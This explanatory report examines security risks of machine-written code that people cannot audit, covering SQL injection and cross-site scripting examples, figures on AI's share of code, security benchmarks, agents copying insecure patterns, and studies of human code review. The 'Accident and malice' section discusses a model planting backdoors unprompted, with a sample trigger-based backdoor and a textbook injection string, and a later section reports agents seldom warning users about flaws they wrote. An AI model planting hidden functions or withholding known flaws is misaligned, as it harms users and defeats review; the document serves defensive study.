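# Security risks of machine-written code that people cannot audit

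## What makes machine-written code opaque, and why is that a security problem?

A computer program starts as text called source code. Other programs translate that text into a binary, the machine instructions that a processor carries out. For most of the history of computing, people typed the source code themselves, but large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce much of it. Early tools built on these models finished a line that a programmer had begun. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and tests, and carry out programming tasks by itself. The person who set the task receives a batch of changes, sometimes thousands of lines long, and decides whether to accept it.

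Many people accept machine-written changes to code without fully understanding them. Code is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot establish its behaviour by reading it in the time they have. Opacity therefore depends on the readers and their schedule as well as on the text. The same thousand lines may be clear to a specialist with a free week and opaque to a team lead with twenty other changes to approve that morning. Opaque code can be sound, but the people responsible for it do not know whether it is, and one bad line can be enough to expose a company's data.

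### A query that passes its tests

Suppose an online shop lets customers look up their orders by typing their name. The orders sit in a database, and the shop's program requests them in SQL, the standard language for such requests. In Python, the code might look like this:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

The first line glues the typed name between two quotation marks. If the customer types Alice, the database receives `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Alice'` and returns Alice's orders. The code works for Bob too, and for a name that is not in the table it correctly returns nothing. A set of tests with those three cases passes. Now somebody types this in place of a name:

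```
' OR '1'='1
```

The database receives:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark at the start of the input has closed the one that the programmer opened, so the rest of the input is no longer a name. It has become part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and a stranger gets every customer's orders. This is SQL injection. The repair is to send the command and the name separately:

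```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
```

The question mark reserves a place for a value, and the database treats whatever arrives there only as a value. The hostile input now makes the database search for a customer whose name is the text of that input.

The flawed line is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner does not permit. The hostile input is an exploit, an input or program that uses a vulnerability. Security specialists keep two public lists. The CVE catalogue records individual known vulnerabilities in particular products, and the CWE list records types of weakness, including SQL injection (CWE-89). SQL injection is an old and well-understood mistake, but researchers still test for it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) had agents build web applications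 to 24 designs and tested for SQL injection in 19 of them, more than for any other weakness.

A tester who happened to enter the name O'Brien might have caught the shop's mistake, because the apostrophe breaks the command and produces an error. A reader who knows the pattern would spot it at once in a two-line listing, but in a change of several thousand lines, they would have to still be paying attention when they reached it.

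### How much code machines write

Estimates of the share of new code that comes from AI depend on who is counting and what they count. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), wrote in *Cloud Next '26* in April that 75% of new code at the company was AI-generated and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn. *AI and Secure Code Generation*, by the security researchers Aitel and Geer (2025), gave a figure of 25% for the end of 2024. Pichai did not say whether he was counting lines, characters or changes, and "AI-generated" may well include short completions that an engineer accepted one at a time. Sun and colleagues repeat the 75% as "agent-generated" code, which is a stronger claim than Pichai's.

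Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 the company could attribute to its model Claude more than 80% of the lines it merged into production (the code that runs its products), up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a looser estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. When an earlier version of the 90% claim was circulating, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide average for merged lines nearer 50%, with only a minority of teams at 90%. The 50% figure is now out of date, but the gap shows how much the share depends on which code is counted. Individual engineers can have higher shares, but these do not represent the whole company. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported that Boris Cherny, the head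 of Anthropic's coding agent, had written no code for more than two months.

The best evidence for the profession as a whole is a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July 2026. According to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% of them used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. JetBrains counts testers, data scientists and system architects as developers, though about nine in ten respondents were programmers. JetBrains sells coding tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

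JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that developers in the same survey said agents had written, on average, about 47% of their last month's code in full. The developers had written about 38% with some AI help and about 27% by hand. These figures add up to 112% because respondents picked ranges, such as 21% to 40%, and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. The 47% is therefore an average of rough estimates. It also weights all developers equally, however much code they produce, so if heavy users of agents produce more lines than their colleagues, the agents' share of all lines is higher than 47%.

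Agent use is harder to measure in public code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate by Robbes and colleagues that between 22% and 29% of more than 120,000 public projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. In a small live sample, Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* found an agent's mark on 21% of the 600 most recent public pull requests, which are proposed changes awaiting acceptance. Counts that depend on such marks are minimums because many agents leave none and work under the developer's own name, as *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) points out.

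### Why people cannot simply read it

Machine-written code is opaque partly because there is too much of it for people to review. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says human review has become a bottleneck. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week.

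Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied how AI tools affect code reviewers, using work records from 718 firms that adopted the tools at different times. According to Infobae's summary of the results, *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), lines of code rose by 30% after agents arrived, and the average wait between submitting a change and merging it grew by 49%. The share of changes that reviewers sent back for correction almost doubled, and the share of staff who review code grew by 14%. Reviewers were reading more code but falling behind. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers, whose commits rose by 180% with the full range of AI tools while their software releases rose by only 30%.

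Elsewhere, people seem to have stopped reading the code. Amplifying looked at 268 agent-written pull requests that established public projects merged in July and August 2026, and 54.5% had no human reviewer on GitHub. The sample is small, and whoever ran the agent may have read the code before submitting it, but an outsider couldn't tell from GitHub whether they had.

The volume of code is an old problem, since nobody has ever read a whole modern operating system. But when people typed the code, nearly every line had at least one human reader, the person who typed it, whereas a line written by an agent may not have been read by anyone.

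Code can also be opaque because of its form. If the shop's program were written in C and shipped as a binary, the dangerous quotation mark would appear only as a byte with the value 39 among millions of others. Heavily optimised or tangled source code can be nearly as hard to follow. This obstacle has existed since the first compilers, the programs that turn source code into binaries, and AI has so far changed it less than the other causes of opacity. Agents mostly write ordinary source code, and many of Anthropic's staff consider Claude's code about as easy to understand and build on as their colleagues' code.

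A reviewer who finds the shop's query will want to know why it does not use the question mark. A human author can answer that the line was a quick fix, or that the names come from a fixed list and never from a customer, and the answer tells the reviewer what else to check. Machine-written code may have no author who can answer. Aitel and Geer expected this to get worse as AI systems set more of their own goals: "we'll lose track of why the code even exists." Sun and colleagues asked agents to explain vulnerable code they had written, and in 76.5% of cases the agents replied that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. However, an agent composes such an explanation when asked, and it may not be the actual cause. The intent behind old systems can also be lost when their authors retire, but with machine-written code it can be missing from the day the code is written.

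The last obstacle is that the person responsible for the code may not have written it. People who write a program themselves know which parts are delicate and which inputs they never considered, but someone who approves an agent's work has to work this out from the code. In a survey of 377 engineers and managers by the trade publication LeadDev, only 26% were confident that they understood AI-written code as well as human-written code, and 58% grasped only its general intent, Inc. Russia reports. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* cites a TestMu AI survey in which 81% of software teams had merged AI-generated code that they did not fully understand. TestMu AI sells testing services, and plenty of human-written code is not fully understood either. Programmers have always relied on colleagues' code and outside components that they never studied, but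 they used to know the code they submitted under their own names. Now they may know it no better than someone who had no part in the change.

### Accident and malice

The shop's flawed query could be there for three different reasons, and the text of the line would be identical in each case.

It could be an accident. The agent produced a common pattern that happens to be unsafe, and nobody wanted the result.

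It could be malice by a person. Somebody who wants the shop's data might arrange for the line to be there, and it would then serve as a backdoor, a function put into a program on purpose and kept hidden, which gives someone access or control. A cruder backdoor looks like this:

```python
if name == "blue-heron-4471":
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders")
```

The strange name is the trigger, the input or condition that activates hidden behaviour. No tester will type it by chance, but anyone who reads these two lines will be suspicious. The injectable query is the better disguise, because its author can always call it a mistake. A person can also work at a distance, through a component, tool or update that the shop trusts, which makes it a supply-chain attack. The aim may be to install malware, software made to harm or spy on those who run it. (A virus, strictly speaking, is malware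 that copies itself into other programs.)

The cause could also be malice by the model, which means that the AI system inserts a harmful function that neither its developer nor its user wanted, because training has left it disposed to do so. Malice here means that the model was steering towards the outcome rather than making a mistake, and doesn't imply that it has feelings. If a person tampered with the model to get this result, the malice is that person's. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into insecure output, attacks on the models, and downstream effects such as flawed code in the training data of later models. None of these categories covers a model that plants a backdoor unprompted.

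A search that covers more of the code will tend to find more accidental flaws, because nobody has hidden them. Someone who plants a flaw, however, can put it where reviewers look least and choose a form that the usual tools miss. One planted flaw could also lead to many accidental ones. Sun and colleagues found that agents copy insecure patterns from the code around them, and they note that an adversary could plant the first one.

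### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about all this is a chain:

1. Machines write much important code.
2. People cannot audit that code.
3. Unaudited code can hide flaws or malicious functions.
4. Existing checks miss some of them.
5. Attackers, or the code's own hidden functions, can then do harm.

Machine-written code can increase security risk even if it is no worse than human code. Suppose a team using agents merges eight times as many lines as before, as Anthropic's engineers do, and the agents make half as many dangerous mistakes per line as people. The team then ships four times as many dangerous mistakes as before, unless it also catches more of them.

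The figures on AI's share of code measure how much code AI writes and are little guide to how important that code is. Google's production code is clearly important, and Sun and colleagues note that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, now has a formal policy on AI-assisted contributions. But C and C++ programmers, who write much of the low-level software that other software depends on, still write 38% of their code by hand, and JetBrains found them the slowest to hand work to agents.

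"Cannot audit" is also too strong if taken literally. The evidence supports the narrower claim that many people cannot audit the code properly at the speed their firms have chosen. In the LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said that staff still check most or all AI-written code by hand, and a firm could decide to ship less and read more carefully.

Automated tools can also check code without a person reading it. Static analysis, which inspects code without running it, can trace a customer's input into the shop's query and raise a warning. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to provoke failures, would eventually try a stray quotation mark. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that in their own security tests, a successful exploit proves that the code has a flaw, but a failed one does not prove that the code is safe. Static analysis and fuzzing share this limit.

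A stronger guarantee requires a specification, an exact statement of what a program must and must not do, such as "no customer ever sees another customer's orders". The shop's three tests did not cover that requirement. Someone can then try to prove mathematically that the program meets the specification, and confirm the proof with a proof checker, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows the rules. Even then, people must trust the checker, the database, the hardware and the rest of the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must be correct for its security guarantee to hold.

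Aitel and Geer call a flaw a hazard wherever it sits in the code, and a risk only when an attacker can reach and exploit it. If the shop's query runs only on an internal page, with names from a fixed list, the line is still flawed, but a stranger can't exploit it. That protection ends when a person or an agent reuses the line on the public site.

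## How often does machine-written code contain accidental vulnerabilities?

The best-known early measurement dates from 2021, when Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, then a tool for completing half-written code. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* they gave it programming situations in which a careless answer would be insecure, and about 40% of its completions were vulnerable, according to Kraishan (2026) in *Not All Agents Are Equal*. People still quote the figure, although today's agents have little in common with that Copilot. Because the researchers picked situations where mistakes are likely, the figure doesn't show how often Copilot's ordinary code was vulnerable. Most later tests also use risky tasks, so their results can't be used to estimate what share of all machine-written code is flawed.

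### Short functions, graded by a scanner

The security company Veracode runs one of the most widely quoted current tests, described in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). A model completes an unfinished function, guided by a comment explaining what the function should do. The test has 80 such tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four weaknesses. Each task can be completed securely or insecurely, and the instructions do not mention security. Veracode then runs its own static analyser over the answer, which passes if the analyser finds no known vulnerability.

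Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average pass rate of 56% in July 2026, almost the same as a year earlier, across the more than 100 models tested since the programme began. Of the 11 models on the latest leaderboard, GPT-5.5 did best with 68%, and six scored between 50% and 53%. Veracode's spring update had reported higher scores, 70% to 72%, for the GPT-5 models that reason at length before answering.

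Pass rates vary widely by type of weakness. In *Why AI coding is widening the software security gap*, Wysopal, Veracode's chief security evangelist, gives pass rates of 83% for SQL injection and 87% for the choice of encryption algorithm, but only 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to send a malicious script to somebody else's browser. For example, if the online shop answers a failed search with "No orders found for" followed by whatever name the customer typed, and that "name" is a piece of JavaScript, the browser runs it. An attacker can put the script into a link and send it to a customer, and when the customer opens the link, the script runs with their login. In log injection, the input contains a line break and a forged entry for the shop's log file.

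So models now usually avoid the mistake in the shop's query. They still make the other two most of the time, and this goes a long way towards explaining why the average hardly moves. Each weakness accounts for a quarter of the tasks. A model that got every SQL and encryption task right and every other task wrong would score 50%, which is about where most of the latest models are. (The four rates that Wysopal gives average 49% rather than 56%, so they presumably describe a different set of models from the headline figure.)

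Veracode attributes the failures to old, insecure code in the training data and to the difficulty of tracking user input through a program. The test format may also contribute, because a model is given one function without the rest of the program, which may already have made the input safe. A human programmer might also reasonably leave that job to other code, but the analyser still has to pass or fail the function. Veracode also tested the models without the tools that let an agent run and correct its code.

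Veracode sells code analysis and its press release recommends its own products as the remedy, but researchers using other scanners also find low pass rates. For *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write Python for 26 risky tasks and checked the code with CodeQL and Bandit. The share of first drafts without a warning ranged from 31% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the four, to 54% for Opus 4.8.

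### Whole applications under attack

A static analyser can flag harmless code and miss dangerous code, so other researchers run the program and attack it. *BaxBench* (Vero et al., 2025) tests models by having them write the entire back end of a web application, the part that runs on the server and handles the data. The testers start each program, check that it works, and then run exploits against it. To test for SQL injection, they would send something like the hostile "name" from the shop example and see whether other people's records come back. A failed exploit doesn't prove that a program is secure, so the programs may be less secure than their scores suggest.

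In early 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o1, produced working programs 62% of the time, and testers could break into about half of each model's working programs on average. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) reports that by the end of that year, 81% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's programs worked and 60% were both working and secure, which means about three-quarters of its working programs withstood the attacks. In a small test in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), 26 of 28 applications built in a single framework worked, and 17 of those also withstood attack. With a security reminder written to match the tests, the number that worked and withstood attack rose to 23.

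These scores depend heavily on who writes the exploits. Von Arx and colleagues had GPT-5 write new exploits for the same 28 applications and ran them against the same model-written programs. The new exploits marked more than twice as many programs as insecure. The researchers checked all 71 of GPT-5's exploits by hand and found only one unsound, so most of the additional flaws were probably real ones that the human experts had missed. On 40 new applications built in the same way, 83% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's programs worked, but only 36% both worked and were secure.

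Whole-application tests can show progress that Veracode's cannot. A model that writes the whole application decides where to make input safe, and an exploit should fail wherever the model does this. Many web frameworks neutralise scripts in text by default, so a program may resist cross-site scripting even if the model never considered it. Whole-application tests also cover more weaknesses than Veracode's four, and an improvement in any of them can raise the score. But a program must work to count towards the score, so the score can also rise because models have become better at programming in general. The share of working programs that are secure is a better measure of progress in security.

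That share has risen on harder tasks too. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 186 feature requests from real open-source projects, all of which human programmers had originally implemented with vulnerable code. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working solutions to 57% of the requests and secure ones to 11.8%. Endor Labs, another security company, has since given newer agents the same tasks and told them to follow good security practice. The table combines results from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and two posts by Compagna (2026), *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* and one on OpenAI's models.

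| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor with GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code with Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Endor Labs gives no credit for a solution that the model remembered from training or looked up. The real fixes are public, and this deduction lowered Claude Opus 5's security score from 46.4% to 32.4%. Even with the best agent, more than half of the working solutions had the vulnerability that the hidden tests check for.

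### How one flaw becomes a template

Sun and colleagues ran two experiments to measure how strongly agents copy insecure patterns from surrounding code. They kept the task the same and changed only the surrounding code.

In the first, agents had to write a new web back end. The 96 tasks covered 24 designs, each in four frameworks. The project folder was either empty or contained up to five finished applications that the agent did not need, in either an insecure or a repaired version. The three agents ran GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Compared with an empty folder, insecure applications lowered the share of new programs that both worked and were secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and repaired ones raised it by 4.4, a difference of 7.8 points between the two. The existing applications made little difference when their flaws were of a kind that could not occur in the new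 one, so the agents were evidently picking up particular patterns rather than becoming less careful in general.

The second experiment used five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the document software Ghostscript. If a programmer forgets a check in these languages, the program can read or write outside the memory set aside for it, which attackers can often exploit. Sun and colleagues found 20 places where people had once made this mistake. They removed the code there and asked an agent to rewrite it from a description that did not mention the danger. They also edited similar code elsewhere in the project to either include or omit the safety check. Then they built the program and ran it on an input known to crash the flawed version.

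One of these places was in OpenSC, which handles smart cards. The missing code needed to check that some data would fit in the space reserved for it. A neighbouring file contained much the same logic, with the check in one version of the project and without it in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol read that file in both versions and wrote the check only in the version where the file had it.

Across all 20 places and five models, the secure share was 35.4 points lower when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. The comparable figure from the first experiment is 7.8, not 3.4, because 7.8 also compares insecure surroundings with secure ones. The effect is probably larger in the second experiment because the agents had to read the surrounding code to do the job, and because Sun and colleagues selected places with similar code nearby, which makes copying easy. Such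 places are not rare, though. Of 804 known flaws that people had repaired by changing a single function, 253 had closely similar code elsewhere in the same project.

When the researchers told agents to follow the project's style, a common request, the gap grew to between 39 and 55 points, depending on the model. Warning agents about existing bugs, or giving them a general reminder about security, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points.

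Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review the flawed code they had each written in the second experiment. On average, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Without being asked, agents rarely mentioned it: Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three models never did. A second pass over the code would therefore catch many of these flaws with little extra work, although checking code it has just written is only a small part of an AI reviewer's job.

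Once somebody accepts the flawed code, it becomes one of the examples that the next agent reads. Sun and colleagues expect flaws to multiply in this way, but they measured only a single step. As a rough estimate, if every failure in GPT-5.6 Sol's results counts as a vulnerability and the risk rises linearly with *x*, the share of similar code that is already flawed, then the chance that a new piece of code is flawed is 0.09 + 0.49*x*. If nobody repairs anything, the flawed share drifts towards about 18%, where *x* = 0.09 + 0.49*x*. Copying would therefore roughly double the 9% that the agent produces when the similar code is clean, but it would not make all the code flawed. Even a project where all the similar code was flawed would slowly improve, because 42% of the new code would be sound. These estimates apply to places where people had already made a mistake, so neither the 9% nor the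 18% is a rate for ordinary code.

### Flaws in published software

Laboratory tasks cannot show how many flaws get past tests and reviewers into software people use. Researchers at Georgia Tech have tried to count them since May 2025. Their tracker, Vibe Security Radar, starts from public security advisories and finds the change that fixed each vulnerability. It then traces the project's history back to the change that introduced the vulnerability and looks for the signature of an AI tool, such as a line naming Claude Code as co-author. Finally, a language model checks whether that change caused the vulnerability.

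Georgia Tech SSLab's tracker, *Vibe Security Radar*, had found 78 vulnerabilities by 24 March 2026, where its published coverage ends, and 43 of them were critical or high in severity. One is in wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library. Several are in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people control through chat services. OpenClaw can restrict access to a list of approved users, but with one chat service it checked display names as well as account numbers against the list, so anyone could get in by setting their display name to an approved user's number. With another service, an empty list let everybody in. Code like this may contain no line that looks dangerous by itself, so a scanner that searches for known patterns could easily miss the flaw.

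The count rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. More AI use would produce such a rise even if the code were no worse than before. So would more tools labeling the code they write, or a burst of advisories about one project.

The count of 78 is certainly too low. The tracker had scanned 46,831 advisories, but only 24% came with a fix that it could trace, and it cannot detect AI tools that leave no signature. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, estimated that the real number was 5 to 10 times higher, as quoted in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, which would mean roughly 400 to 800 by late March. Zhao was extrapolating from projects like OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories but only about 20 with clear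 traces of AI. Other projects may differ.

*LLMVul* (2026) found signatures on only 2.2% of 321,000 commits, whereas the developers in JetBrains' survey thought that agents had written nearly half of their recent code. Tools differ in how reliably they sign commits, so a high count for Claude Code in the tracker does not show that its code is worse. Coding tools also help to fix vulnerabilities. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) identified 448 advisories in which a tool had openly helped with the fix, and Claude was named in 306 of them. In one case reported in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), Copilot introduced a command-injection risk into the networking project hysteria2 and later helped to remove it.

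### Is human code any better?

None of the figures so far shows that machines write less secure code than people. Veracode did not give its 80 tasks to human programmers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues chose only tasks for which a human had written vulnerable code, so the human score is zero by design. An agent that solves 37% of these tasks securely has avoided mistakes that the programmers made, although it might make others that they avoided.

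Kraishan compared human-written and machine-written code in pull requests made to public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Of the 8,933 that could be analysed, 1,225 came from people and the rest from five commercial agents. Kraishan searched the added lines for text patterns that suggest any of eight weaknesses, such as a password written into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the humans'. Most of the difference came from passwords and from commands that execute arbitrary text as code, both of which were rarer in the agents' work. The rates per line were about equal.

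The averages obscure differences between products. Cursor's rate was 1.6%, while Claude Code's was 9.5%, twice the human rate. But Claude Code's typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for humans, and was several times longer than any other group's. Longer changes have more room for flaws.

This evidence is useful but weak on security. Pattern matching cannot determine whether an attacker could exploit the code, and it would miss a problem like the one with OpenClaw's display names. An early version of one pattern flagged ordinary import statements as a weakness, which inflated the count for that category about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it. People may also have given the agents easier tasks, and the agents date from mid-2025, several generations ago. Earlier experiments that compared programming with and without an AI assistant do not settle the matter either, since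 Kraishan describes their conclusions as partly conflicting.

Whether human code is the right comparison depends on the decision. A firm choosing who should write a particular function needs to know which author makes fewer mistakes after the firm's review. *Between the Commits* (2026) points out that both benchmarks and studies of finished repositories miss the errors that authors catch before they save a change, and the effort of catching them should count too. A firm that wants to know how exposed it is must also consider the volume of code. On Kraishan's figures, a team that switched from people to agents would have more suspect changes than before once it merged about 1.6 times as many changes. Anthropic's eightfold increase is far above that threshold, so it would mean more suspect changes unless the company's newer models or its checks are correspondingly better.

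### The same mistake in many projects

Two human programmers who forget a check will often forget it in different places. A model used by millions of people may leave it out in the same place again and again, and an attacker can take advantage of that. Suppose it takes a week to find a flaw in a website and a minute to try the same attack on another one. If a thousand shops each have a flaw of their own, finding them all takes a thousand weeks. If one model has given them the same flaw, it takes a week and about 17 hours. The attacker need not even touch a victim during the first week. Anyone can ask the same model for an online shop a hundred times and study which mistakes keep coming back. (Models also repeat invented names for software packages, which attackers can register and fill with malware.)

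The evidence that this happens across separate projects is still indirect. Surikov ran each task ten times per model and set-up, with an automatic repair step, and the final verdict on the code was the same in about four runs out of five. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), a scanner raised 853 warnings about 675 pull requests by AI agents. A few types of weakness dominated, including database queries and system commands built by joining pieces of text, as in the shop. But two programs can both be open to SQL injection and still need different attacks, and agents vary their code with the framework and the project around it. Human programmers have also copied the same insecure examples from tutorials for decades.

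Repetition also helps defenders, because one scanner rule can find every copy of a familiar mistake, but repairing the copies is harder. When many websites share a flawed component, its maintainers can publish one CVE entry and one corrected version, and everyone who uses the component can find out that they need to update. When a thousand shops each have the same flawed line of generated code, they have no common component to update. If one owner finds and fixes the flaw, the others will probably never hear about it.

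## How well do human reviewers find flaws in code?

In code review, somebody other than the author reads a change to a program before it goes into the product. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM turned this into a formal procedure with six stages: planning, an overview, preparation, a group meeting to go through the code line by line, rework, and a follow-up. Researchers who studied these inspections broadly agree that they were good at finding defects. But they were slow and hard to schedule, and most organisations have replaced them with lighter forms of review.

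Today an author usually submits a change through a tool that displays the altered lines. Colleagues comment on particular lines when they have time, the author revises the code, and somebody approves the result. Google requires this for every change to its main body of code. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) studied about 9 million reviewed changes there and found that review was quick and usually involved one reviewer. The changes were small, with a median of 24 lines. One of Google's first employees told the researchers that the company had introduced review mainly to make people write code that other developers could understand.

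### What reviewers comment on

For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft in the early 2010s, and 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, more than gave any other reason. But only 78 (14%) of the 570 review comments that Bacchelli and Bird sorted by subject concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, and 5 concerned security. Twice as many comments suggested cleaner or more readable code as concerned defects.

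*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported a similar figure from Microsoft, where about 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect. A blog reply, Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, correctly objects that this percentage doesn't measure the detection rate. If 15 of 100 comments concern defects, reviewers may have caught all 15 defects in the code, or 15 out of 150.

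Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) analysed 135,560 code review comments from OpenSSL, an encryption library, and PHP, a programming language. Reviewers had raised concerns about 35 of 40 categories of security weakness, so as a group they could recognise most kinds of flaw. But even this many comments can't show how many flaws the reviewers missed.

The Microsoft studies are more useful on what reviewers need. The programmers Bacchelli and Bird interviewed said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and those surveyed said that finding defects took more understanding than any other goal of review. Reviewers often talked to the author in person to get that understanding. According to Czerwonka and colleagues, the code's authors found only 33% of reviewers' comments useful when the reviewers were seeing a part of a program for the first time, but 67% by the third time.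 Comments also became less useful when a change touched 20 files or more. An agent therefore makes review harder when it makes large changes to code that nobody on the team knows well.

### Experiments with known flaws

In a 2013 experiment, also included in the Berkeley dissertation *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three types: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, and cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send an unintended request. Nobody found all seven. Some reviewers did much better than others, but neither experience nor education predicted who would. Reviewers who found more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so a firm could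 not simply trust the reviewer who reported the most.

Those 30 people knew they were looking for security flaws, whereas ordinary reviewers often aren't told to look for them. In 2021, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 people, most of them software developers, a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. Each person saw one of two versions. In one, the program inserted the user's text directly into an SQL query, as the online shop does. In the other, employees could buy extra days off, but the program did not check that the number was positive, so anyone who entered minus five days would receive money instead of paying it. The researchers did not mention security until after the review, when they told people that the change contained a vulnerability, without giving its type, and let those who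 had missed it look again.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment with 150 people and 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws. It could copy sensitive account details into an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. They asked one group simply to review the code and told another to look for security problems.

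| Flaw | Found without a security prompt | Found with one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Negative number of days (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Account details in the log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Outdated password protection (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

For the 2021 experiment, the last column counts everyone who had found the flaw by the end of the second look.

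The prompt helped with every flaw and took almost no effort, so part of the problem is attention. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) found the same thing in a survey of about 180 developers. Only 9 mentioned security when asked which issues they focus on during review. After the researchers brought up security, 111 said they always considered it.

But telling reviewers to look for vulnerabilities does not give them knowledge they lack. Even after the warning, 15 of the 80 people who reviewed code with the textbook SQL injection missed it. Of the 45 who missed the negative-number flaw, several said they had mistaken an ordinary bug elsewhere in the code for the vulnerability. In the 2022 experiment, two more groups got the security instruction plus a checklist that covered both flaws. One checklist had only seven questions, all chosen to fit this particular change. Neither group did significantly better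 than the people who had only the instruction.

These were short pieces of unfamiliar code, and the reviewers had nothing at stake. Braz and colleagues acknowledge that people reviewing their own product might be more attentive, but warn that larger changes are harder to review. The researchers also did not try to disguise the flaws, whereas an attacker would, as whoever planted the backdoor in the xz compression software did. Detection rates for malicious code are therefore probably lower.

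A firm can assign more than one reviewer. If each independently finds half of the flaws, two will together find 75% and four about 94%. But reviewers with similar training tend to have the same gaps in knowledge, so a flaw that few developers have heard of may get past all four. The evidence from real projects is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 3,000 open-source projects which concluded that review reduces security bugs. They also cite a study of Chromium, the basis of Google Chrome, that contradicts earlier findings in favour of more reviews and more reviewers.

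### When a machine wrote the code

Early research on AI assistants raised another worry, that people who use them become overconfident. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), Perry and colleagues found that people who programmed with an assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. Perry's experiment predates today's agents, and similar ones have partly conflicting results. Models now write better code, so the security result may no longer hold. The confidence result depends on people as well as models, and people have misjudged AI's help in other ways. Wu and colleagues also cite a study in which experienced open-source developers believed that AI tools had sped them up when they had taken 19% longer.

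Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Most said that agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. The researchers recruited participants through social media and a paid survey panel, so the sample does not represent the whole profession. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers had trouble reviewing unfamiliar agent-written code and sometimes relied on passing tests as evidence that it was correct.

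Even among the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or opening a file, without looking closely. Such an action can delete data or expose a password and leave no trace in the code that the developer later reads.

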